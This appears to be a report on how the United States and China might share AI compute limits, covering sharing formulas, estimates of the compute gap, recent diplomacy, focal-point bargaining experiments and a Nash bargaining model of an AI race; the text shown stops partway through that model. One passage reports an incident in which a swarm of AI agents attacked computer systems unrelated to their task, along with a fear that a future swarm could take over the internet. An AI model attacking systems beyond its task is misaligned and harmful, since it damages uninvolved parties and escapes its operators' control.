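# Equal or Proportional AI Limits: Focal Points, Fairness and the Alternative of Racing

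## AI limits and the formulas for sharing them

An AI limit is a rule that caps how much computing power a developer or country may use, how large a single AI system may become, or how fast new systems may improve on old ones. As of early December 2026, no such limit binds the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. To agree on one, their governments would have to settle how much each country could have. They would start from very unequal positions, because the United States has roughly nine times as much computing capacity for AI as China.

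Setting the same limit for the United States and China is easy to state, and on paper it would erase the American lead. A ratio based on present strength would keep that lead, but the Chinese government would have to agree to the lower limit. Governments have faced this choice before, over battleships, nuclear missiles, tanks and greenhouse gases, and have sometimes settled on equal numbers and sometimes on ratios. The outcome depends largely on what each side expects to get from an open race if the talks fail.

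In this report, compute means the computing capacity (chips, data centres and power) that developers use to build and run AI. The leader is the side with more compute, today the United States, and the follower is the side with less, today China.

### What a limit could restrict

Companies train an AI model, which can occupy a large data centre for months, and then deploy it by running copies for users. A limit can apply at either stage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous kinds of research. This strict design would stop dangerous advances until developers could make them without the risk of catastrophe, while the public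 kept today's beneficial applications.

Milder versions are called pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI (the most capable current models) more slowly than is possible. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a cap on the compute companies use for research and development, while deployment continues as before. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that American law include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help.

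Only some of these designs require deciding each country's share. A cap on the size of a single training run can be the same for every developer, much as a speed limit is the same for every driver. A cap on a country's total compute is a quota, and someone has to decide how large each country's quota is. The examples below use caps on total compute because they show the sharing problem most clearly.

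### Why two rivals might want one

The case for slowing down rests mostly on the fear that developers will lose control of what they build. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for now supporting a slowdown. The first is that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, because AI does a growing part of the work of building the next AI. The second is what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The economic damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to back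 international efforts at pacing, though the letter does not define how pacing would work.

The two governments don't have to like each other to agree on AI limits. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that limits would serve the Chinese Communist Party's own interests, because the party wants above all to stay in power and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos would threaten that. The report adds that the party probably believes it can control its own companies and sees more danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. This is a guess about what Chinese leaders think, and there is little public evidence for it. Xi Jinping did call for AI to remain "always under human control" in a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization,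 a Chinese initiative, which is consistent with the guess but doesn't confirm it.

A government may want slower AI but be unwilling to slow down alone. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Parrack disagrees, arguing that the United States has so much more compute that it can slow its research and still stay ahead, but the Trump administration has so far reasoned as Bessent does. An agreement that bound both countries would answer Bessent's objection, but a government that wants both to slow down may still reject the specific limits proposed.

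### Five formulas

In this example, a leader has 90 units of compute and a follower has 10. Only the proportion matters here, not what a unit consists of.

Under a *freeze*, each side stays at its present level. The leader keeps 90 and the follower keeps 10, so neither side has to scrap anything, and the ratio remains 9 to 1 for as long as the agreement lasts.

An *equal ceiling* is one maximum that applies to both parties. If they set it at 50, the leader must give up 40 of its 90 units, a cut of 44%, while the follower may grow fivefold. If they set it at 90, the leader keeps all its units but cannot add more, and the follower may catch up.

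A *fixed ratio* sets the two limits in a stated proportion, such as 5 to 3. The parties must also choose a level. If the leader's limit is 60, the follower's is 36, so the leader must cut by a third, while the follower may have 3.6 times what it has today. An unequal ratio can therefore require a large cut from the stronger side if it is less unequal than the current ratio between them.

Under an *equal-percentage rule*, both sides cut what they have by the same percentage, or may use the same percentage of it. If both cut by half, the leader goes from 90 units to 45 and the follower from 10 to 5, so the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio is also unchanged if each side may devote a fifth of its compute to research, which gives the leader 18 units and the follower 2.

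A *headroom formula* lets each side grow by a stated margin above its present level. With headroom of 10 units each, the leader may go from 90 to 100 and the follower from 10 to 20. The follower doubles while the leader grows by 11%, and the ratio drops from 9 to 1 to 5 to 1, but the leader is still 80 units ahead. Whether the leader has conceded anything depends on which of these figures its officials watch. If the margin is instead 10% for each side, the limits are 99 and 11, and the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

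| Formula | Leader's limit | Follower's limit | What the leader does | What the follower may do | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 | 10 | stops | stops | 9:1 | 80 |
| Equal ceiling of 50 | 50 | 50 | cuts 44% | grows fivefold | 1:1 | 0 |
| Equal ceiling of 90 | 90 | 90 | stops | grows ninefold | 1:1 | 0 |
| Both halve | 45 | 5 | cuts 50% | cuts 50% | 9:1 | 40 |
| 5:3, leader at 60 | 60 | 36 | cuts 33% | grows 3.6-fold | 1.67:1 | 24 |
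| Headroom of 10 each | 100 | 20 | grows 11% | doubles | 5:1 | 80 |

The two equal ceilings show that the level of a ceiling matters as much as its equality. An equal ceiling of 10 would force the leader to scrap 89% of its compute and give the follower immediate parity without building any data centres. An equal ceiling of 200 would constrain neither side at signing, since the leader could more than double its compute and the follower could grow twentyfold. A leader that would reject the first ceiling might readily accept the second. The level also matters when limits are set by ratio. A 5:3 ratio gives the follower 54 if the leader is limited to 90, but only 9 if the leader is limited to 15, in which case even the follower has to cut.

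A side may also remain below its limit for years. While a follower at 10 cannot get more chips, a ceiling of 90 works like a freeze on both sides. If the follower can double its compute every year, it would reach 50 in about two years and four months, and 90 in a little over three years. If its compute grows by only 20% a year, it would take about twelve years to reach 90. So a leader might accept equal limits because it expects the follower to take a long time to reach them, and a follower might hold out for a higher limit than it can yet use.

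Every formula except an openly unequal ratio, such as 5 to 3, treats the two sides the same in some way. A freeze holds both at their current levels, a ceiling sets the same maximum for both, a percentage rule gives both the same percentage cut, and a headroom rule gives both the same margin. The freeze, percentage and headroom formulas start from what each side has now, so the parties must first agree on what that is, which is harder than it sounds for compute.

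### How large the gap is

The 90:10 example follows the ratio of about 9 to 1 in total compute that Parrack published on October 29, 2026. In April, *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) had put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, define a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by how effective each processor is.

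The newest estimate, from the research firm Rhodium Group, is lower, partly because it compares different quantities. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and starts from a gap of 6 to 1. It estimates that the gap would double to 12 to 1 in 2027 if the United States strictly enforced its controls on smuggled chips and on capacity that Chinese firms rent remotely, and stopped licensing the better American chips. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 1 up to 17 to 1, depending on American policy and on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

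Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many chips China has. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the Trump administration thought the Chinese company Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it could make about 800,000. Outsiders don't know the rate of smuggling well, and analysts also have to guess how many years a chip lasts. The American lead is larger in current production than in existing stocks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the American chip designer Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, is holding Huawei back for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030 even as that shortage eases.

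These disagreements would matter more to some formulas than to others. If the combined total is 100 units, the leader has about 86 and the follower 14 at a ratio of 6 to 1, or about 92 and 8 at 12 to 1. A freeze would give the follower nearly twice as much on the first count as on the second. An equal ceiling would be 50 units on either count, and the leader's cut would change only from 42% to 46%.

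The gap in what the models can do is much smaller. Parrack puts the American lead in research and development at a few months. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies and favours tight export controls, describes them as "not far behind" in model intelligence and held back by their compute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study from August (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates China at parity with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing.

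Other analysts express the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, found Chinese models trailing American ones by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These percentages depend heavily on the test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that a British and American study gave Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, a score of 32.2% on cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A score that is 6% lower also doesn't translate into any particular number of months, let alone chips.

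China has about a ninth of the United States' compute but is only months behind. Bloomberg Intelligence points to efficiency, as Chinese firms build leaner models and may accept somewhat lower performance. Anthropic points to loopholes in the export controls. Under either explanation, the two countries look very unequal if negotiators count chips and nearly equal if they compare ability, so a disagreement about what to measure can also be about how much each country gets.

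### Where the diplomacy stands

AI companies called for a slowdown before any government did. Amodei's September 2026 essay set out three steps. AI companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for pacing. A formula for sharing limits would be needed at Amodei's third step.

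Within days, President Trump rejected the proposal to pace AI. He said the United States had to stay ahead of China, Hsiao (2026) reported on September 14 in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. Meanwhile, at a summit in New Delhi, Xi offered developing economies a China-led network for open-source AI. Hsiao adds that the executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable.

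According to the Center for American Progress, many observers took a post by the state broadcaster CCTV as China's terms for talks. The first was that the two sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States prove any rules "equally effective against its own companies". This second term is a demand for equality, but not for an equal ceiling, because a rule can bind both countries' companies in the same way and still leave one country with nine times the compute of the other, as a freeze would.

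The two governments agreed to something narrower, much as Campbell (2026) had expected a few days earlier in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*. During Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed both. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Xinhua bulletin uses "artificial intelligence". Neither government has made clear what would count as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance, as quoted by Stan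 (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An agreed limit on compute would presumably fall under that warning.

Bessent described the agenda more fully on November 10, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. It covered best practices for testing advanced models before release, ways of keeping human judgment in command, and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that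 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By November 28 neither side had explained how this would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

None of these accounts includes a numerical limit. Even the Center for American Progress, which wanted the September talks to take up pacing, proposed no figure. It asked for a hotline, a shared definition of a security threat, a working group, open publication of safety research and a joint statement. Everything the two governments have agreed on so far applies to both in the same words and contains no quantity to divide. Compute ratios do come up in American politics, but as targets that the United States would enforce alone through its chip exports. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, would allow chip sales to China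 only while the United States has at least ten times as much compute as China. Amodei also opposes relaxing export controls, though he wants to coordinate with China on safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

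## Why equal numbers are easy to agree on

Two governments that both want a limit can still fail to agree on one, because many different limits would be acceptable to both. Suppose, in the 90:10 example, that both sides would prefer a deal to an open race if the leader got between 50% and 80% of the permitted compute. The leader would want 80% and the follower would want the leader held to 50%, but each would accept the other's figure rather than race. Each has a rough idea of how far it could push the other, but their preferences alone don't determine where in that range they will settle.

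In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that bargainers in this position tend to settle on whichever outcome stands out, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with its merits. He called such an outcome a focal point. The parties settle on it because each expects the other to expect it. An even split is the most familiar example, but the argument also applies to ratios and freezes. Later experiments found that some focal points are much less effective at producing agreement when the parties prefer different outcomes.

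### The regress of expectations

Schelling gave 40 people the following problem. Two players have to divide $100 without talking to each other. Each writes down a claim. If the claims add up to $100 or less, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. Of the 40 people, 36 claimed $50.

Claims of $70 and $30 would have paid out just as well. But a player who claims $70 needs the other to claim $30 or less, and the other has no reason to do that unless they expect the $70 claim. That expectation depends on what the first player expects, and so on without end. Logic alone doesn't resolve this, but the players can settle on $50 because both notice that it stands out and assume that the other has noticed too.

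Schelling thought the difficulty remained even when the players could talk. Most negotiations have a range of outcomes that each side would accept rather than leave without a deal. Anywhere in that range, at least one side would concede more if it had to, and the other side usually suspects this. A side therefore can't hold its position just by announcing that it will go no further. How much each side concedes depends on how firmly it expects the other to hold.

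A negotiator who wants to stop conceding needs a stopping point that the other side will recognise. Schelling gives the example of a party that has been demanding 60%. If it retreats to 50%, it can hold firm there, but if it retreats to 49%, the other side will assume that it is still giving ground and will wait for more. The reason for stopping at half may not be strong, but the party can at least defend it by asking, "If not here, where?" In the AI example, a leader that has come down from 80% to 50% can point out that one more step would make it the weaker party, whereas a leader that offers 53% has no comparable reason to refuse 52%.

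Schelling made another argument about talks with a fixed deadline, which *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2014) describes and then tests. Just before the deadline, neither side has time to answer an offer, so both must make their final choice at the same moment, and the negotiation becomes the silent game. If both know that the silent game would end in an equal split, neither will accept less than half beforehand.

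An even split can be mathematically neat without being fair, as when someone splits the difference over a kidnapper's ransom demand. Schelling regarded the even split of $100 as fair only in the sense that the players know nothing that would make it unfair, such as where the money came from or who needs it more. With AI limits, however, the two governments know a great deal that could make an equal ceiling look unfair to one of them, starting with who built the data centres.

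### Equal shares and their rivals

Schelling observed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in "something as crudely simple as equal shares", in shares proportionate to a common magnitude such as national product or population, or in the shares that parties agreed on in an earlier, logically irrelevant negotiation. He gives the example of the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s. Governments considered many formulas for funding it, then settled on a flat 1% of gross national product.

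An equal ceiling is the equal-shares solution for AI. A freeze, or a cut by the same percentage, sets shares in proportion to existing compute. A ratio of 5 to 3 would follow the precedent of 1922, when the naval powers used it for battleships. The theory of focal points suggests that a limit of 1 to 1 or 5 to 3 has a better chance than one of 2.3 to 1, because nobody could justify choosing 2.3 over 2.2 or 2.4, but it doesn't single out equality.

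A freeze also gives both sides an obvious place to stop. Schelling noted a strong attraction to the status quo and to natural boundaries, and tested the latter with a map on which two commanders had to halt their troops without communicating. If their lines overlapped or left a gap, the troops would clash. A river crossed the map, and 14 of 22 people playing one commander and 14 of 23 playing the other stopped at it. "Stop building" is a similarly obvious line. Officials can recognise it without settling whether the American lead is 6 to 1 or 12 to 1, although they would need a count to enforce it. A headroom formula has no such line, because a margin of 10 units is no more obvious than a margin of 12.

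Equal limits fix the ratio between the two sides but not the level, and several levels stand out: the leader's present 90 units, the 50 each that would split the present total evenly, or some round number that neither side has reached. Two governments could quickly agree that their limits should be equal and still take years to agree on the number.

Which of the conspicuous formulas stands out most depends partly on the information in front of the negotiators. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a tax bill of $25 without talking, and if their offers fell short, each would have to pay the whole $25. The logic is the same as in dividing a sum of money, but most players abandoned the even split. In proportion to their incomes, 7 of 10 people with the low income offered $10, and 5 of 6 with the high income offered $15. When Schelling cluttered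 the question with details of family size and spending habits, most people went back to splitting the bill in half.

Schelling concluded that much of a negotiator's skill lies in framing the problem before formal talks begin. American officials would presumably want a proportional rule based on chip counts, because it would keep the American lead. Chinese officials might prefer one based on population, which would give China about four times the American share. National income could favour either country, depending on whether economists adjust it for prices. If the tax problem is a guide, so many competing figures might lead both sides back to equal numbers. The tax problem is weak evidence, though, because only a handful of people answered its informal questionnaire.

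Having several prominent options can also make it harder to coordinate. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, paid pairs of students $5 each if they picked the same item from three without talking. When the options were two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% picked Tianjin, the odd one out. When the options were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% picked Shanghai, while 33% picked Lincoln and 29% picked Washington. The difference was still easy to see, since 92% of another group named Shanghai when asked to find the odd one out. Negotiators can talk to each other, unlike the students, but they may face a similar problem when considering an equal ceiling, a freeze and a historical ratio, because each formula is famous enough to distract from the others.

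### Labels weaken when interests diverge

The first careful experiments used games in which the players wanted the same thing. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared what people pick on their own with what they pick when they have to match a partner. According to the American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017), people who simply had to name a year or an English city often gave their year of birth or their home town. When they earned money for matching an anonymous partner's answer, most wrote 1990, the year of the experiment, and London. They had asked themselves what the other person would think of, as Schelling's theory requires.

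Rival powers may want to agree, but their interests also conflict. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how even a very small conflict affects coordination. Two players chose between X and Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When both letters paid each player $5, 76% chose X, which gave two randomly paired players a 64% chance of matching. When X paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and Y reversed the amounts, only 52% chose X. The chance of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% they would have got by tossing coins. With the larger prize raised to $6 or $10, it was still only 46% or 47%.

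*Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) suggests why a difference of only ten cents disrupted coordination so much. The study repeated the games with 142 German students, who worked in teams of two and had to explain their choices to their partners in writing. When the payoffs were equal, the students wrote about the labels, and many looked for a rule that both teams could follow. When the payoffs differed, most began by assuming that the other team would go for its own larger prize, then reasoned about how to respond. One student thought a difference worth four euro cents was small enough to give up, expected the other team to think so too, and therefore chose the letter that paid the student's own team more. If both teams reason this way, each chooses the letter that pays it more, and they fail to coordinate.

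These results are evidence against relying on focal points that rest only on a label, such as a river on a map or a ratio borrowed from an old treaty. They are weaker evidence against equality, because the payoffs themselves make an even split stand out. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, a survey by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), organises the whole field around the distinction between label-based and payoff-based focal points, and reports that the payoff-based kind generally does better against competition.

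In a 2014 experiment, Isoni and colleagues compared the two kinds when players could communicate. Two players at computers saw a grid with a base for each of them and several discs, each worth a few pounds. They had 90 seconds to claim discs, see each other's claims and change their own. If they were still claiming the same disc at the end, both got nothing. The positions of the discs didn't affect the payoffs, but they suggested that each player should take the discs nearer their own base. The 312 participants each played 18 games.

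When the discs allowed an even split, the players usually chose it. When two £5 discs lay nearer to different bases, 155 of 156 pairs took one each. In one game the layout suggested a split of £4 to £6, but 57 of 72 pairs still divided the money equally. In another the layout suggested £3 to £7, and no pair followed it. Position mattered when the discs were worth £5 and £6, which made an even split impossible. The £6 disc went to the player whose base was nearer in 58% of pairs in one set of sessions and 69% in the other. With discs worth £3 and £8, position made little difference, and more than a fifth of the pairs ended with nothing.

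The experiment also cast doubt on Schelling's argument about deadlines. If the last moment decides the outcome, the layout should have mattered most to pairs that were still bargaining near the end, but it mattered mainly to pairs that settled within the first minute. In pairs that took longer, both players usually demanded the larger share and waited for the other to give in. A conspicuous solution seems to have helped people who were already inclined to settle much more than those who wanted to hold out.

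### The price of equality

Splitting a fixed sum evenly doesn't reduce the total. An equal ceiling may destroy a good deal of value if the leader has to scrap working data centres that the follower can't replace for years. Experiments have found that people won't give up very much for the sake of equality.

In the disc experiment, players could sometimes get equal payoffs only by leaving a disc unclaimed. With discs worth £5, £5 and £1, they could take £5 each and leave the £1 disc. Only about 9% of pairs did so, even when the layout suggested it. With three £5 discs, between 6% and 11% of pairs left the third disc unclaimed. Most of the others agreed on £10 for one player and £5 for the other.

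Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2015), in *Focality and Efficiency-Equality Tradeoffs in Bargaining*, varied in smaller steps how much players had to give up for equality. They had 112 people bargain in pairs over short lists of possible deals, with two minutes to exchange messages and click on the same deal. In one series, the unequal deal always gave 40 points to one player and 120 to the other, while the equal deal grew steadily worse. In half of the games either player could be the one to get 120, and in the other half only one of them could.

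| Points for each player in the equal deal | Pairs choosing it when either player could get 120 | Pairs choosing it when only one player could |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 93% |
| 70 | 83% | 91% |
| 60 | 79% | 64% |
| 50 | 46% | 32% |
| 40 | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 7% | 0% |

Support for equality drops gradually while the equal deal gives the worse-off player more than the unequal one would, then collapses when both deals give that player 40 points. Support also falls as the favoured player's prize grows. When the equal deal was 50 points each and either player could come out ahead in the unequal one, 71% of pairs chose equality over a split of 40 and 70, 46% over 40 and 120, and 36% over 40 and 240. If the players had mainly disliked inequality, support for the equal deal should have risen as the alternative became more unequal.

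Herreiner and Puppe, whose results Galeotti and colleagues discuss, found more support for equality. In their experiment, 22 of 48 pairs chose 45 points each over a split of 46 and 75 that would have left both players better off. The two players had different opportunities from the start, because the goods they were dividing were worth different amounts to each of them. Isoni and colleagues suspect that their own players accepted unequal shares more readily because the rules had given both the same chance of getting the larger one. The United States and China also start with different opportunities, so Herreiner and Puppe's result may be more relevant to them.

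The right-hand column of the table is closer to the AI case than the middle one. Where either player could get the larger share, the equal deal was also a compromise between two unequal ones, and Galeotti and colleagues think this made it more attractive. Nobody is proposing a limit of 9 to 1 in China's favour. If the serious proposals run from a freeze at 9 to 1 down to an equal ceiling, equality is at one end of the range and the compromise is somewhere in between, perhaps at 3 to 1. If China opened by demanding limits based on population, equality would move back towards the middle, which may be a reason for China to do so.

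A high enough ceiling on AI compute would give both sides the same limit without taking away any compute the leader already has. Even under a lower ceiling, the compute the leader gives up wouldn't simply be a loss, because both governments would be signing in order to restrain AI. Only what the leader gives up beyond what safety needs corresponds to the missing points.

People also disagree about what to equalise. In a 1992 game, also by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden and described in the survey by Isoni and colleagues, two players held four aces between them, worth £10 together and nothing separately. When each held two aces, 95% of players asked for £5. When the aces were split three to one, proportional shares would have been £7.50 and £2.50, but about half of the players in each position still asked for £5. Players with one ace were more willing to accept proportional shares (33% asked for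 £2.50) than players with three were to demand them (12% asked for £7.50). An AI leader might well push harder for a larger share than the players with three aces did, since its computers work without the follower's consent, while three aces were worthless without the fourth.

In experiments by Roth and Malouf, which the same survey describes, two players divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a cash prize, which could be larger for one player than for the other. When players knew only their own prize, they usually took 50 tickets each. When they knew both prizes, they often equalised expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, that would mean 20 tickets for the player with the $20 prize and 80 for the other. Equal numbers of chips could lose their appeal in the same way if one side learned that the other got far more out of each chip.

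### From students to governments

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and average earnings were about £15 in the disc experiment and £16 in the one by Galeotti and colleagues. According to the survey by Isoni and colleagues, Parravano and Poulsen tripled the payoffs in games like those with X and Y, and found that players followed the labels more often when their interests coincided, but not when they conflicted. Nobody can run the experiment with stakes as high as those of a national AI programme. The deadlocks over £3 and £8 suggest that a wide gap between winning and losing hinders agreement more than a small one, and the gap between leading and trailing in AI may look very wide to both governments. On the other hand, failing to agree in the laboratory costs players a few pounds, while a failed negotiation over AI could leave both countries in a race that neither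 wants.

Governments, unlike the players, can also negotiate for years instead of 90 seconds and trade one issue against another. A follower might accept a lower limit in exchange for access to better chips, and the limits in the treaty would then be only part of the bargain.

Governments make decisions in groups, which may make it slightly easier for them to settle on a focal point. Sitzia and Zheng, also cited in the survey, found that pairs of people chose the focal option more often than single players did in some of the same games, especially when the options differed little in payoff. Nationality may matter as well. In an experiment by Jackson and Xing with American and Indian participants, the Indians were more likely than the Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while the Americans responded more strongly when the prompt favoured the equal one. A focal point has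 to be obvious to both Washington and Beijing, and they may not find the same option obvious.

The reactions of domestic audiences are harder to test in a laboratory. Schelling suspected that public opinion pushes negotiators towards "fair" results partly because the public, too, needs a simple reason for accepting a settlement. A minister can explain "the same limit for both" in one sentence, whereas a formula weighted by chip performance needs a longer explanation. But one country's public can support a number that the other country would never consider. The tenfold American lead that John Moolenaar wants as a condition for chip sales is simple, round and easy to defend in Congress, yet it would leave the two countries about as unequal as they are now.

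A treaty that allowed the United States 60 units and China 36 would also publicly mark China as the lesser party, in advance and for as long as the treaty lasted. In the disc experiment, by contrast, the players were anonymous, and someone whom the layout put at a disadvantage in one game might have the advantage in the next. None of these experiments measures how much a government would care about being second. Schelling's reasoning suggests that more than pride could be at stake. If shares from one agreement tend to reappear in the next, a government that accepts three-fifths of its rival's compute has reason to fear that others will offer it three-fifths of something else. The same reasoning can make a leader refuse equality. President Trump has said that the United States must stay ahead of China, and an equal ceiling would require it to give up first place.

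### Whether salience explains anything in advance

Critics can fairly complain that almost any settlement looks conspicuous once it has happened. Equal limits can be explained by the focal pull of equality, a ratio by precedent, and a freeze by the status quo. Schelling's example of the relief agency has this weakness. The 1% formula was simple, but Schelling acknowledged in a footnote that it was also the one the United States preferred, and American influence would explain the result just as well. The economist Robert Sugden, one of the experimenters, suggested to the American Economic Association that focal points may have helped the superpowers stay out of each other's spheres of influence in Hungary in 1956 and in the Cuban missile crisis. He may be right, but nobody recorded that prediction beforehand.

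Experimenters can test whether focal points explain outcomes or merely relabel them by measuring what stands out before they observe the bargaining. In the method that Mehta, Starmer and Sugden developed, one task has people pick whatever they like from a set, and another pays them for guessing what someone else picked. The answers show which options are prominent before anyone plays for a match. Isoni and colleagues stated three hypotheses about their discs and tested each one. The layout determined who took which disc when the shares were equal, and in some of the games it tilted unequal shares towards the favoured player. Contrary to the third hypothesis, it did not make players give up money for equality, which shows that the theory's predictions can fail.

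The evidence on equality itself is less clear. People may split a sum evenly because half is conspicuous, because they dislike unequal outcomes, or because they would feel guilty about taking more. In their survey, Isoni and colleagues say that researchers have not finished separating these motives. Negotiators may not care which motive applies as long as the equal number holds. But the motive matters if conditions change, because a government that accepted equality only as a convenient stopping place might abandon it once another formula became just as obvious.

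Researchers could apply the same method to AI limits before any talks begin, by asking former officials in both countries which formula they would choose and which one they think officials on the other side would expect. If the answers converged on an equal ceiling, researchers could predict that negotiators would agree on one. If the Americans named a freeze and the Chinese named equality, both formulas would be conspicuous but neither would decide the outcome, which would depend on how well each country could do without a deal.

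## Bargaining when the alternative is a race

A government that expects to do well in a race can reject a deal that a weaker government would have to accept, and both governments know it. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) expresses this idea as a formula. When applied to AI limits, the formula usually gives a ratio between those of a freeze and an equal ceiling, and the ratio moves towards equality as the race becomes more dangerous.

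### Nash's solution

Nash considered two people who could cooperate in several ways and had to agree on one. He assumed that each could put a number, called a utility, on how much they valued every outcome. A gamble is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, so a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 4 is worth 7. He also assumed that both people are highly rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences completely. If they fail to agree, each gets a fallback, worth d1 to one person and d2 to the other.

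Economists before Nash had mostly thought that the result would depend on the bargainers' skill or psychology. Nash instead wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should satisfy. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists four:

- Efficiency: no other settlement would make both people better off.
- Symmetry: if the two people are in interchangeable positions, they gain the same amount.
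- Invariance: the settlement doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: striking out options that the two would not have chosen anyway doesn't change what they choose.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. If u1 and u2 are what the two people get from a settlement, they should choose the settlement that makes this product as large as possible:

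(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

To prove this, we can set both fallbacks to zero and choose units so that the settlement with the largest product gives each person exactly 1. If the utilities in another available settlement added up to more than 2, a lottery between it and (1, 1) could have a product above 1, which contradicts 1 being the largest. The available settlements therefore all lie within a larger, symmetrical set whose outer edge is the line where the two utilities add up to 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1). The extra settlements are irrelevant alternatives, so (1, 1) must also be the answer to the original problem.

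In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a few belongings. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also gave up a box, the gains would be more equal, at 8 and 6, but the product would fall to 48. If the two can also pay each other money, and both value it at face value, Nash's rule gives them equal profits. More generally, whenever one side can pass value to the other without loss, the rule gives each its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

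### A race that may end in catastrophe

A simple model shows what this means for two countries racing to build AI. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that an open race ends in a catastrophe for both countries with probability p, and that a catastrophe is worth 0 to each. If there is no catastrophe, one country wins and gets all the influence over what follows, which is worth 1. The leader wins with probability q. The fallbacks are then:

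- for the leader, d1 = (1 − p)q
- for the follower, d2 = (1 − p)(1 − q)

An agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe to p'. It also divides influence between the countries in the same shares as their permitted compute. If the leader's share is s, the agreement is worth (1 − p')s to the leader and (1 − p')(1 − s) to the follower. Giving each side its fallback plus half of the gain, and solving for s, produces the leader's share under the Nash solution:

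s = 1/2 + (1 − p)(2q − 1) / (2(1 − p'))

Suppose the leader would win 80% of the races that end safely (q = 0.8). This figure is a guess that lies between the leader's 90% share of the compute and the near parity of the AI systems themselves. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 10% under an agreement and 40% in an open race.

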